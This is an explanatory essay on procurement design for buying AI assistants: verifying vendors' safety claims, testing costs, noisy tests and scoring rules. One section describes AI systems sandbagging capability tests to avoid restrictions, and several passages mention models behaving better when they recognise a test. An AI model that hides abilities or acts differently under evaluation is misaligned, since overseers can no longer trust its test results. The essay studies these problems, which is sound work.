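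Luck can decide ranks even when nobody is gaming them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 cases in which one provider's model ranked directly above another's on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be good evidence that the higher model was better, even before accounting for hidden versions. A city that awarded points for leaderboard rank would often be rewarding vendors for luck.

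For the few larger leads, Yang and Chen ask how many hidden versions the provider could have tried before the lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how alike the versions are, because similar versions tend to get the same questions wrong and so give the provider fewer chances of a lucky score. In their scenarios, 27 related versions leave as much room for luck as five to 19 unrelated ones. They suggest that leaderboard operators ask each provider how many candidate versions it had, and for a record showing that it fixed the list before seeing any results.

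### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a wider theory on the same kind of one-sided evidence, with AI systems as the agents instead of vendors. A designer wants an AI system to act on the designer's behalf but doesn't know the system's abilities or goals. The system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but it can't fake an ability it lacks.

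Bergemann and colleagues write t ⊵ t′ when a system of type t can pass every test that type t′ can, and can therefore pose as t′. They assume that if one type can pose as a second, and the second as a third, the first can also pose as the third. The revelation principle failed in the earlier example, where a quick check exposed claims more than 20 points too high, because C could pose as B and B as A, but C couldn't pose as A. They prove that the principle holds under their assumption, so the designer need only consider mechanisms in which the system reports truthfully and then does what the designer recommends.

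Whether a system shows its abilities depends on what the designer does with the results. In the sandbagging example, the designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems also have goals closer to the designer's, the designer wants to give them more freedom, so they show what they can do. The designer then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If more capable systems have goals further from the designer's, the designer would want to restrict any system that proved capable, so capable systems pretend to be weak. The designer can then do no better than to skip the test and give every system the same permissions.

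Vendors have similar incentives when they decide whether to reveal a useful skill or a dangerous one. Another of the paper's results, a method that gets AI systems to report honestly on one another by rewarding accurate reports, is harder to apply to vendors. The method relies on unlimited rewards that cost the designer nothing, while vendors want money, which buyers have in limited amounts.

The one-sided structure fits a vendor's claims best when they are about skill and the test questions are new. If C's assistant doesn't know the city's permit rules, it can't answer questions about them correctly just because it is taking a test. The structure fits less well when safety depends on how a system chooses to behave. Bergemann and colleagues allow for a system that pretends its goals are better than they are, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

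Disclosure stops working if vendors train on the test, because C can then get the same 95% result as A. Every vendor can report that score, so the city learns no more from the results than it would from unsupported claims, even though it paid for the test.

Training on similar material can have a milder effect. When Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in their models' training data from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. But a city's own test would probably be much more like ArenaHard than like a website with a constant supply of new voters.

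Outsiders often have to take a developer's word that it didn't train on a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which it announced o3's score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal. The paper also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks.

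These cases don't show that most published scores are inflated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared how capable models looked on benchmarks that leading laboratories publicise and on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for particular benchmarks or reporting scores selectively. However, the comparison counts a benchmark as publicised if any leading laboratory has ever reported a score on it, so it could easily miss one company manipulating its results on one test.

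Testers have to release their questions for others to check a result, but vendors can then train on them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, notes that the more prompts are public, the harder it is to show that a model wasn't trained on them. It recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. A city could keep its questions secret until every vendor had submitted a final version, show each vendor its own graded answers afterwards, and write new questions for the next tender.

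## How much testing before the award keeps claims honest?

If the city tests every bidder's assistant on secret questions before it awards the contract, no vendor gains by overstating its safety rate. Fewer tests may be enough, because a vendor that might be tested has a reason to tell the truth. That reason is stronger when a test is more likely and when the vendor loses more by failing it.

Suppose A and B bid honestly in the second-score auction, and C claims 95% instead of its true 70%. C's score rises to $700,000. It has to match A's $550,000, so the city pays C $400,000 and C earns $150,000. Now let q be the chance that the city tests the apparent winner, and let F be a fine for a false claim, on top of losing the contract. C's lie doesn't pay if

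(1 − q) × $150,000 ≤ q × F, which means q ≥ $150,000 / ($150,000 + F).

With a fine of $150,000, the city has to test half the time. With a fine of $1,350,000, it has to test only one time in ten. C would have lost an honest tender, so without a fine it risks nothing by lying, and the city has to test it every time. Bigger lies require more testing. If C claims 100%, it earns $200,000 if it isn't caught, and the $150,000 fine deters it only if the city tests at least 57% of the time.

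Fines are limited in practice, so it matters how well tests alone can keep vendors' claims honest. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) analyses the problem of limited fines.

### Testing only the claim that would win

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study a buyer that can't use money to keep claims honest. Several candidates want one prize. Each knows how much the buyer would gain by choosing that candidate, and the buyer can find out by paying for a check. Their examples include a government choosing a town for a new hospital and a venture capital firm choosing a start-up. A tender fits the model if the city fixes the price beforehand, say at $420,000, so that vendors compete on safety alone.

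Under the best rule, the city names a favoured vendor and a threshold in advance, then subtracts the cost of a test from each vendor's claimed value. If the results for all the other vendors fall below the threshold, the favoured vendor wins and the city tests nobody. If any of them is above it, the city tests the vendor with the highest result, which may be the favoured one, and hires that vendor if its claim is true.

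No vendor can win by lying under this rule. Only the favoured vendor can win without passing a test, and only when its rivals' claims are all low, in which case it would have won whatever it claimed. No vendor would want to change its claim even after seeing all the others.

To see why the rule is good, suppose a city always tests the vendor with the highest claim. Every claim is then honest, but the city sometimes pays more for a test than the best vendor is worth. It could skip the test in those cases and hire nobody. Hiring a vendor at random would be better, since each is worth something, and hiring the same vendor, say A, in all those cases would be better still. A then gets the contract whenever its rivals' claims are low, whatever it says about itself, so the city doesn't need to test A when only A's claim is high.

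These steps don't rule out some more complicated rule that does even better. The proof that none exists rests on the fact that a liar's chance of winning depends only on its claim and not on its true rate. Let p(t) be the chance that a vendor claiming t wins, q(t) the chance that it wins after a test, and φ the lowest chance of winning that an honest vendor can have, however bad its system. A liar claiming t wins only if the city doesn't test it, so honesty requires

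p(t) − q(t) ≤ φ.

To run as few tests as possible, the city sets q(t) = p(t) − φ. Guaranteeing a vendor some chance of winning therefore saves tests, but it sometimes means hiring a worse vendor. For a given threshold, the city's gain is linear in these guarantees, so the city does best at an extreme, giving one vendor the largest possible guarantee and the others none.

The threshold is v* = t* − c, where c is the cost of testing the favoured vendor, t is that vendor's unknown value to the city, and t* solves

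E[t] = E[max(t, t*)] − c.

The left side is what the city expects if it hires the favoured vendor untested. The right side is what it expects from testing when the best rival is exactly at the threshold. Suppose the city thinks each vendor's safety rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70% and 100%, and a test costs $24,000. Then t* is $820,000, and the city runs a test if any rival of the favoured vendor claims more than 82%. If a test costs $6,000, the threshold is 76%. If it costs $150,000 or more, the city never tests. With tests at $24,000 and vendors A, B and C, the city tests A and hires it, whichever of the three the city favours.

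All else equal, the city should favour a vendor that is probably better than the rest, one whose quality it is less unsure about, or one that is expensive to test. The last of these creates a bad incentive. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that vendors may try to raise the cost of checking them in order to become the favourite, which an AI vendor could do by charging for test access or limiting how many questions a tester may ask. (Being the favourite isn't always worth much. In one of their examples, the favoured candidate wins only slightly more than 1% of the time.)

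A public buyer that must treat bidders alike can't favour one of them, but it can favour its existing service. If the city's telephone helpline is good enough, the best rule is to keep it unless some vendor's claimed value, minus the price and the cost of a test, exceeds the helpline's value. Under this rule, the city tests every vendor it is about to hire.

Fines reduce the amount of testing needed here too. If winning is worth the same to every vendor and the city can fine a liar f times that amount, the city needs to run each test with probability 1/(1 + f) instead of every time. This is the formula from the start of the section, with the fine expressed as a multiple of the value of winning.

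### Too few tests, or too little knowledge

A single contract needs only one test as long as the claims are honest, but a buyer with several contracts may have fewer tests than winners. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024) solve this problem, again without payments, in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*. Suppose a state has ten identical pilot contracts and enough staff to test three vendors. It could test the three vendors with the highest claims, hire them if they pass, and draw lots for the other seven contracts. The state would get honest claims but would award most of the contracts by chance.

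The state does better with two cutoffs. A vendor gets a contract if its claim is above the higher cutoff and among the top ten, or above the lower one and among the top three. The state tests up to three of these winners, chosen at random, and raffles off the remaining contracts. Some lies would now escape a test, but a weak vendor has no reason to lie, because its chance in the raffle is as good as its chance of getting away with a lie. This is true only on average, because a weak vendor that learned of ten very strong rivals would expect no contracts to be left for the raffle, and would lie. The state therefore has to keep the claims sealed, which it didn't need to do under the favoured-vendor rule.

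The threshold formula also assumes that the buyer knows how likely each safety rate is. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, look for the rule with the best worst case, given the little that the buyer does know. They find that a favoured-vendor rule is still optimal, but the threshold changes a lot. In the running example, with tests at $24,000:

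| What the city knows about each vendor's rate | It runs a test if a rival claims more than |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 70% to 100% is equally likely | 82% |
| Only that it lies between 70% and 100% | 72.4% |
| The range, an average of 85%, and that vendors' rates are independent | 87.4% |
| The range and the average only | never |

The last row looks odd because the city knows less than in the row above, yet tests less. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, reach the same answer and help explain it. In their worst case, the vendors themselves know nothing beyond the average, so a test would reveal nothing worth paying for. The cautious buyer therefore hires the vendor with the highest average without testing.

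That advice is reliable only if the buyer has an accurate estimate of the average. Hospitals know roughly how often experienced surgeons succeed, but a city buying its first AI assistant has no comparable record from which to learn that vendors average 85%. If the city knows only the range, it should test almost every time.

### Checking higher claims more often

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) work out how much more often a buyer should check a high claim than a low one. Their main example is a take-home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can call a few of them in to retake it. To apply this to vendors, suppose the city hires A, B and C for three different departments and pays each a bonus of $100,000 times its grade, which is supposed to equal its safety rate.

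The rule must meet three conditions. Telling the truth must be a vendor's best choice whatever the others do. An honest vendor must never get a grade below its true rate. And no grade may be lower than −x, where x is the largest fine. If x = 0, a vendor that lies can lose its bonus but can't be fined.

The city chooses a cutoff g. A vendor that claims g or less gets a grade of g, and the city doesn't check it. The city checks a claim t above g with probability

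(t − g) / (t + x).

The grade is t unless the buyer checks the claim and the claim is false, in which case the grade is −x.

The proof that honesty pays is short. Call the probability of a check q. A vendor that falsely claims some t above g can expect a grade of

(1 − q)t − qx = t − q(t + x) = t − (t − g) = g.

A vendor that falsely claims a rate of g or less also earns g. So a vendor earns g on average from any lie, while telling the truth earns it the higher of g and its true rate. This holds regardless of what other vendors claim or how common each safety rate is.

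With g = 0.6, the city checks the three vendors' honest claims this often:

| Claim | No fine (x = 0) | Fine of $100,000 (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 37% | 18% |
| 85% | 29% | 14% |
| 70% | 14% | 6% |

The city runs 0.8 tests on average without the fine and fewer than 0.4 with it. In both cases, C can expect a bonus of $60,000 if it claims 95%, and gets $70,000 if it tells the truth.

A higher cutoff means fewer tests but overpays weak vendors. If g is 0.85 and there is no fine, the city checks only A, about 11% of the time, but C gets $85,000, which is $15,000 too much.

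No other rule that meets the three conditions gives a better trade-off. Under any such rule, let g be the highest expected grade a liar can get. Every honest vendor must get at least g, or it would lie, so the rule inflates weak vendors' grades at least as much as the cutoff rule does. An unchecked claim of t must get a grade of at least t, so the city has to check it with probability at least (t − g)/(t + x) to keep a liar's expected grade down to g. So if some vendors may have a true rate of zero and the city can't impose fines, it must check every vendor to avoid inflating grades.

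Meir and colleagues tried the rule on the distribution of scores in the SAT, an American college admissions test. Without any fines, a teacher could keep the average overgrading below 5% of the grade while checking only 20% of students. So few checks are enough because few students score near zero. To choose the cutoff well, the buyer needs to know roughly how rates are distributed. It can estimate this for each vendor from the other vendors' claims, so that no vendor can influence its own cutoff. This requires no extra checks, but with n vendors it adds at most 1/n to the average overgrading, which is small for 1,000 students but large for three vendors.

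The rule breaks down if tests are imprecise, because an honest A might score 93% on a random sample and be treated as a liar. Meir and colleagues therefore offer another rule for noisy tests. The city checks a claim t with probability t. An unchecked vendor gets t + ¼, and a checked one gets 2s − ¾, where s is the measured rate. If the vendor's true rate is r, its expected grade is

¼ + r² − (t − r)²,

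which is highest when t = r. This is a proper scoring rule, a payment that is highest on average for an honest report. It never relies on proving that anyone lied. But it is expensive: the city checks A 95% of the time and overgrades it by about 20 points on average. More elaborate versions overgrade less, but they need larger fines or more checks.

These rules also grade each vendor separately, whereas a tender has only one winner. C gives up a sure $70,000 if it lies in the bonus scheme, but it has no such payment to lose in the tender, where it gets nothing if it is honest. If the city tested a 95% claim only 37% of the time and couldn't impose a fine, C could expect about $95,000 from lying. To deter the lie with a 37% chance of a test, the city would need a fine of about $257,000. So the exact percentages don't apply to a tender, but the principle of checking ambitious claims more often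 does.

### What a safety test costs

These rules are worth the trouble only if tests are expensive. The fees for running an AI system through a test are often small compared with a $400,000 contract. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that help with everyday tasks, put seven agents through about 1,000 runs each. It estimates the fees at $50 to $500 per agent and about $1,500 in total. (The prices and usage it lists actually come to about $2,400, with $1,050 for the most expensive agent.)

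Tests of ability vary more in price. Running all forty construction-finance tasks in *CFAgentBench* (2026) five times would cost about $12 to $57 on Anthropic's Claude models. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running one system once through a software-engineering benchmark at several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that such costs burden small academic groups, especially when they want to test many models.

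The price also depends on which vendor's system the buyer tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench, a test of hacking skill, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1 at April 2025 prices. A city can avoid this price difference by requiring bidders to provide free test access, which also removes a vendor's reason to make testing expensive.

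None of these figures includes the staff who write the questions and grade the answers, and a city's own test needs people who know its by-laws. Suppose it costs the city $18,000 to write 1,000 questions and $6,000 per vendor to run the test and grade the answers. The city can put the same questions to every bidder, so testing one vendor costs $24,000 and testing all three costs $36,000. Unchecked claims cost the city $150,000 in the earlier auction, so at these prices it should test all three. The cleverer rules are more useful when there are dozens of bidders, or when specialists must spend weeks on each system, as they might when looking for dangerous capabilities.

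### Who should pay?

The city could instead require every bidder to submit an independent test result. If each vendor has to commission its own questions, the three spend $24,000 each, or $72,000 in total. That is twice what the city would have spent, and two of the vendors get nothing for it. A vendor with a one-in-three chance of winning would need to expect a profit of $72,000 from the contract to recover its $24,000. Some vendors will raise their prices and others will stay away. If B and C both stayed away, A could ask for almost $950,000.

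*Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* analyses costs that every bidder pays, win or lose. Its results apply to testing by analogy, because the spending in its model improves the product, whereas a test only measures it. As the number of bidders grows, each has a smaller chance of winning and invests less, so quality falls. A buyer who knows almost as much as the vendors does best to deal with one supplier and avoid duplicated spending, but competition is worth the duplication when the vendors know much more. Under a mild assumption, it is best to admit either one bidder or all of them, rather than a shortlist.

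That result is a reason to be careful with expensive entry requirements, which tend to limit the shortlist to vendors that can afford them. A city can keep the tender open to everyone by paying for the tests itself.

The city can still charge vendors for tests they fail. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a test's cost to an honest vendor doesn't change the buyer's best rule, as long as it is less than the value of winning, but a cost that falls only on liars lets the buyer test less often. By the formula at the start of this section, a modest fine of $24,000 on Vendor C for a failed test would let the city test a 95% claim 86% of the time instead of always.

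### When the test is noisy

A bill for failing is unfair to an honest vendor that was unlucky, and a noisy test can also pick the wrong winner. If the city scores A and B on 100 random cases each, B's measured score will beat A's about 12% of the time, even though A is worth $50,000 more to the city after costs. With 1,000 cases, this almost never happens. (The same applies to tests on the delivered product. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), the incentive to misreport disappears as the buyer's sample grows.)

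In *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, Sano and Tsuruoka (2026) model a buyer who measures each bidder's quality with a random error and includes that measurement in the score. In a second-score auction, vendors should still bid their true costs, because the error works like a random handicap and an honest bid is best whatever the handicap. The error changes only who wins and what the buyer pays.

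In a first-score auction, noise makes vendors ask for more, because raising the price reduces a vendor's chance of winning by less when luck partly decides the result. In the 2025 version of the paper, Sano and Tsuruoka give a formula for two bidders and evenly spread errors. Suppose A faces one rival whose best score could be anywhere from $400,000 to $600,000, and errors can shift the gap between their scores by up to $100,000 either way, which is roughly as noisy as a test of 100 cases. A would ask for $525,000, compared with $475,000 if the test were exact.

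So under the paper's assumptions, a second-score auction gives a buyer with a noisy test higher quality at a lower price, on average, than a first-score auction. But Sano and Tsuruoka know of no public buyer that uses it, although search engines sell advertising through a similar auction. A city that keeps the usual first-score format has more to gain from a larger test, because vendors lower their prices when the measurement is more precise.

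Human judgement can be noisier than a test with fixed questions. In construction tenders run by Florida's transport department, differences between reviewers scoring the same proposal accounted for about half the variation in quality scores. Takahashi (2015), in *Strategic Design under Uncertain Evaluations*, found that this uncertainty raises the price a buyer can expect to pay for quality. AI tenders that give most of their points to written proposals probably have the same problem.

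One benefit of noise is that it makes collusion harder. In *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025) found that winning bids fell significantly when Japan's infrastructure ministry introduced subjective scoring, in a way that ordinary competition couldn't explain. They argue that partly unpredictable scores made it harder for cartel members to hold one another to their agreement. A city that suspects A and B of colluding might therefore tolerate some noise in scoring their proposals. It has less reason to tolerate noise in the safety test, where an unlucky sample can lead it to award the contract to the less safe assistant.

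## Can testing after delivery work when the tests are imperfect?

A city that tests only the winner, after delivery, saves the cost of testing the losers. But a test with a few hundred cases will sometimes fail an honest vendor or pass a dishonest one. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates work out how such errors affect what sellers claim. Their sellers supply data, such as labelled images, which the buyer uses to estimate some number. Each seller knows its own cost per sample and how noisy its samples are. With n samples of noise level V, the buyer's error is about V/n. The auction has five steps:

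1. Each seller reports a price per sample, p, and a noise level, V.
2. The buyer multiplies them. The result, s = pV, is the seller's price for one unit of information, and the lowest s wins.
3. The winner receives the runner-up's price per unit of information, s₂, which comes to s₂/V per sample.
4. The buyer orders n = √β × V/√s₂ samples, where β measures how much it cares about accuracy.
5. The buyer estimates the noise level from the delivered data. If the estimate is worse than the claim, it pays nothing, though the seller has already borne the cost.

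Suppose β is 250,000. Seller X spends $2 a sample and has a noise level of 8, so its honest score is 16. Seller Y spends $1 a sample and has a noise level of 25, so its honest score is 25. X wins, supplies 800 samples for $2,500 and makes a $900 profit.

Without the fifth step, Y could claim a noise level of 10. It would win with a score of 10 and collect $2,000 for 1,250 samples that cost it $1,250. The buyer would think it had 125 units of information when it had only 50. If Y claimed a noise level of 5, it would collect the same $2,000 for half as many samples.

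If the test is perfect, honesty about both cost and quality is a dominant strategy. A seller that exaggerates its quality gets nothing, and one that understates its quality has to supply more data for the same total payment.

### Strict and lenient tests

With a noisy test, an honest seller's data will look worse than its claim about half the time by chance. If the buyer cancels payment whenever that happens, honest sellers may stay away. An honest winner breaks even only if its chance of passing is at least its own score divided by the runner-up's. For X, that is 16/25, or 64%. At 50%, X would expect to lose $350.

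Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a lenient test, which fails a seller only if an honest seller's data would be better, say, 95% of the time. X then expects to earn $775.

The exact truth is no longer quite the best report. A slightly exaggerated claim improves the seller's score, while a slightly modest one makes it less likely to fail. Hu and colleagues prove that a nearly honest report is always close to the best. The seller understates its quality by a small buffer and raises its price a little to cover the remaining risk of failing. For tests whose large errors are rare enough, the buffer, the price rise and the most that a seller could gain from any other report all shrink at the rate

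√(log N / N),

where N is the smallest number of samples the buyer might order. This expression is about 0.12 for 400 samples and 0.03 for 10,000. The buyer's extra loss from noise shrinks at the same rate.

Hu and colleagues also ran a simulation with CIFAR-10H, a collection of photographs labeled by many people. The buyer wants to know how often people agree with a classifier, and ten sellers offer human labels. A seller's quality is the number of independent opinions behind each image, which the seller could inflate by reusing labels. One seller chooses what to claim while the others tell the truth.

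With no test, the seller did best to exaggerate as much as it could. Its best claim was far below the truth under a strict test, which compared the claim directly with the estimate, but only slightly below it under a lenient test. When the buyer cared more about accuracy and so ordered more data, the best claim moved closer to the truth under both tests, but much faster under the lenient one. The lenient test also made it worthwhile for more kinds of seller to take part.

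### How an AI system differs from data

Data are unusually easy to test. Every sample the buyer pays for is also a test case, so a larger order brings a better test. With an AI assistant, the city has to grade every test case separately. Data also stay the same after delivery, whereas a vendor can update its assistant the week after it passes. A buyer of data can refuse to pay and still keep the data, but a city that cancels its contract has to replace a service that residents use, so the vendor may doubt that the city will cancel.

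The theory also assumes that the estimate gets closer to the true quality as the test gets larger. For an AI system, this is true only if the test cases resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 requests people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The requests came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble deliberate attacks. Testing after delivery has an advantage because the city can take its test cases from questions residents have actually asked.

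### A test with 400 cases

Suppose the city draws 400 questions at random from the assistant's first month and grades the answers. If the vendor fails, it gets nothing, even though it has already paid the full cost of supplying the system.

Vendor A has a true safety rate of 95%, so it makes an average of 20 harmful errors in 400 answers. A strict test allows at most 20 errors and fails A 44% of the time, even if A truthfully claims 95%. A lenient test sets the limit just high enough that a truthful vendor fails at most 5% of the time. For a claim of 95%, that limit is 27 errors.

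In the second-score auction, A has to match B's score of $500,000, so an honest A receives $450,000 if it passes. Each percentage point A takes off its claim reduces the payment by $10,000 but makes A more likely to pass.

| A's claim | A's expected profit, strict test | A's expected profit, lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −$148,000 | $28,000 |
| 94% | −$26,000 | $38,000 |
| 93% | $17,000 | $30,000 |
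| 92% | $18,000 | $20,000 |

As in the simulation, A does best if it understates its rate, by one percentage point under the lenient test and three under the strict one. Even under the lenient test, A would expect to lose money by exaggerating, about $35,000 if it claimed 96%.

The lenient test also works well against vendor C, whose true rate is 70%.

| C's claim | Safe answers needed out of 400 | Chance that C passes |
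|---|---|---|
| 70% | 265 | 95% |
| 72% | 273 | 79% |
| 75% | 286 | 28% |
| 80% | 307 | 0.2% |

To outscore an honest A, C has to claim more than 80%, so it would almost certainly fail and lose the $250,000 it had spent. C could get away with claiming 72%, but that wouldn't win it the contract.

Small exaggerations take many more cases to catch than large ones. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) note in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration of size Δ is proportional to 1/Δ². To catch a two-point exaggeration as reliably as a ten-point one, the city would need about 25 times as many cases, or 10,000.

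These figures assume 400 unrelated questions. If the city instead wrote 16 questions and phrased each one 25 ways, the answers within each group would tend to be right or wrong together. Under a standard correction that Kaur applies to benchmarks, a modest correlation of 0.1 among the answers in each group would make the 400 cases only as informative as about 118 independent ones.

### Rare harms

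Some harms are far rarer than wrong answers about permits, and far worse. An assistant might, for example, tell a resident to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas. If it gives such answers at a rate p, the chance that n independent test cases reveal none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the city needs enough clean cases to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes about 3/p cases, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Kaur gives the exact numbers:

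| Rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

In the earlier example, writing, running and grading each case cost $24. At that rate, the cases in the last row would cost about $7.2 million, 18 times what it costs A to supply the system.

A test this demanding would also fail most vendors that met the standard. If A's true failure rate were 1 in 200,000, half the limit, A would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a failure. If the city allowed one failure, it would need about 474,000 cases to support the same conclusion.

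The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the suites have enough prompts to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts, 59% of the time. A clean result on AdvBench still supports the claim that the harm rate on prompts like these is below about 1 in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that limit instead of just reporting that they saw no failures.

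Testers who look for failures can learn more with less work. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testers using a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe system caused harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000. To know the 90% figure, the team has to try its attack on systems already known to be unsafe. Developers often run such trials but rarely report them. The attack is also less informative if the system recognises a test and behaves differently.

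A city may also be able to extrapolate from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each question in a test set, the probability that the model will respond harmfully. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the set grows, so 1,000 questions can be enough to forecast the highest probabilities among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of questions, so a city would have trouble defending them in a contract dispute, but it could use them to decide where to test further.

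*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates limits on the failure rate of ordinary software by combining random runs with analysis of the program's logic. The method is particularly useful when failures are rare but concentrated in certain kinds of input. It might work for a fee calculator attached to the assistant, but a language model has no comparable readable rules to analyse.

### Vendors that don't know their own safety rate

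A vendor that has never worked with this city's residents and by-laws can only forecast its safety rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that sellers who can't state their data's quality could provide a pilot sample, and the buyer could then test whether the delivered data match it. An AI vendor could run a short pilot and promise that the full service will perform as well as the pilot.

The buyer can also choose its test to account for the vendors' uncertainty. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a company that has private beliefs about how well its product works and decides whether to submit evidence to a regulator. The test's strictness affects which companies apply and what they report, so the regulator has to allow for both when setting the standard. Hossain and colleagues checked the model against public data on drug approvals. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis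 Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the regulator offers a menu of tests at different prices, and each company picks one or stays out based on how likely it thinks its product is to work.

If the buyer wants the forecast itself, it can use a proper scoring rule, which pays the most on average for an honest forecast. Suppose a vendor reports a probability r that its assistant will reach 95% in the first year. Let x be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The city pays a bonus of

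$100,000 × [1 − (r − x)²].

This is a scaled-up version of an example in Liu and Saona (2026), *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. If the vendor believes the probability is 75% and says so, its bonus averages $81,250. If it reports 50% or 100% instead, the average is $75,000. In general, if the vendor believes the probability is p, reporting r reduces its average bonus by $100,000 × (r − p)².

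A cautious vendor may still misreport. A 50% forecast pays $75,000 whether or not the assistant reaches the target, while the honest forecast pays $93,750 if it does and only $43,750 if it doesn't. A small company that couldn't afford the lower payment might choose 50%. Liu and Saona work out how to adjust the payments so that honesty is best for such a vendor, but the buyer has to know how risk-averse the vendor is. Another known solution is to let the score set the vendor's chance of winning a fixed prize, because any vendor, however cautious, wants the highest possible chance of winning.

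### When the forecast also decides the award

A vendor in a tender cares about winning as well as the bonus. Suppose its chance of winning rises in proportion to its forecast, so that a forecast of r is worth B × r on average. If misreporting costs it k(r − p)², it chooses r to maximise

B × r − k(r − p)².

The best report is

r = p + B/(2k).

If the contract is worth $50,000 to the vendor and k is $250,000, the vendor overstates its forecast by ten percentage points. To reduce the overstatement to one point, the city would have to raise k to $2.5 million. A vendor that forecast 90% and missed would then owe about $2 million, which few vendors could pay.

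*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for AI agents that report their confidence before they get permission to act. If every vendor had the same B and k, the city could subtract B/(2k) from each forecast. But a vendor that valued the contract twice as much would inflate its forecast twice as much, and forecasts can't go above 100%, which limits how much high ones can be inflated. Under the logarithmic rule, another common proper scoring rule, the inflation also depends on the true probability, so no single correction would work.

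Economists and computer scientists already knew of this conflict. As Lovén and colleagues explain, Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster has a reason to misreport when its forecasts determine the decision. In 2014, Chen and others found a remedy for forecasters who care only about their score. The buyer gives every option some chance of being chosen and puts extra weight on the scores for unlikely choices, so that no forecaster can gain by influencing the decision. This remedy doesn't work for vendors, because a vendor wants the contract whatever its score.

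Lovén and Tarkoma found that a buyer can live with the inflation if it only needs to decide whom to approve. Suppose the city wants to approve any vendor with at least a 40% chance of reaching its target. Approval is worth $90,000 to a vendor, and k is $1 million. If the city set the bar at 40%, vendors with worse prospects would overstate them to get in. It should set the bar at 70%, because for a vendor at exactly 40%, the cost of reporting 70% is

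$1,000,000 × (0.70 − 0.40)² = $90,000,

the full value of approval. A vendor at 50% gains by reporting 70%, but one at 35% would lose $122,500 to gain $90,000, so it stays honest and the city rejects it. The city approves exactly the vendors it wants, though it can no longer distinguish a 45% vendor from a 65% one, since both report 70%.

The right bar doesn't depend on how common good vendors are, but the city has to know what approval is worth to a vendor. If approval is worth more than $360,000 in this example, no bar will work. This result covers approving vendors one at a time. In a tender with a single winner, each vendor has to beat its rivals' forecasts rather than a fixed bar, and the city needs to know which vendor is best.

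### Paying for the quality delivered

The conflict is hard to avoid because a vendor gains B from winning even if its system turns out badly. The city can change that by making the payment depend on the result.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) does this for a forecaster whose advice determines a decision. The forecaster's score is the decision-maker's actual benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is small enough compared with the difference in benefit between the options, the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a worse option.

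*Multi-dimensional procurement auction under uncertain and asymmetric information* (Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft, 2017) builds a similar idea into a second-score auction. The buyer first announces how precise the forecasts must be. Each vendor investigates its likely quality, then reports its forecast, the precision of that forecast and its cost. The vendor with the highest score wins and gets a first payment equal to the value of the quality it forecast minus the runner-up's score.

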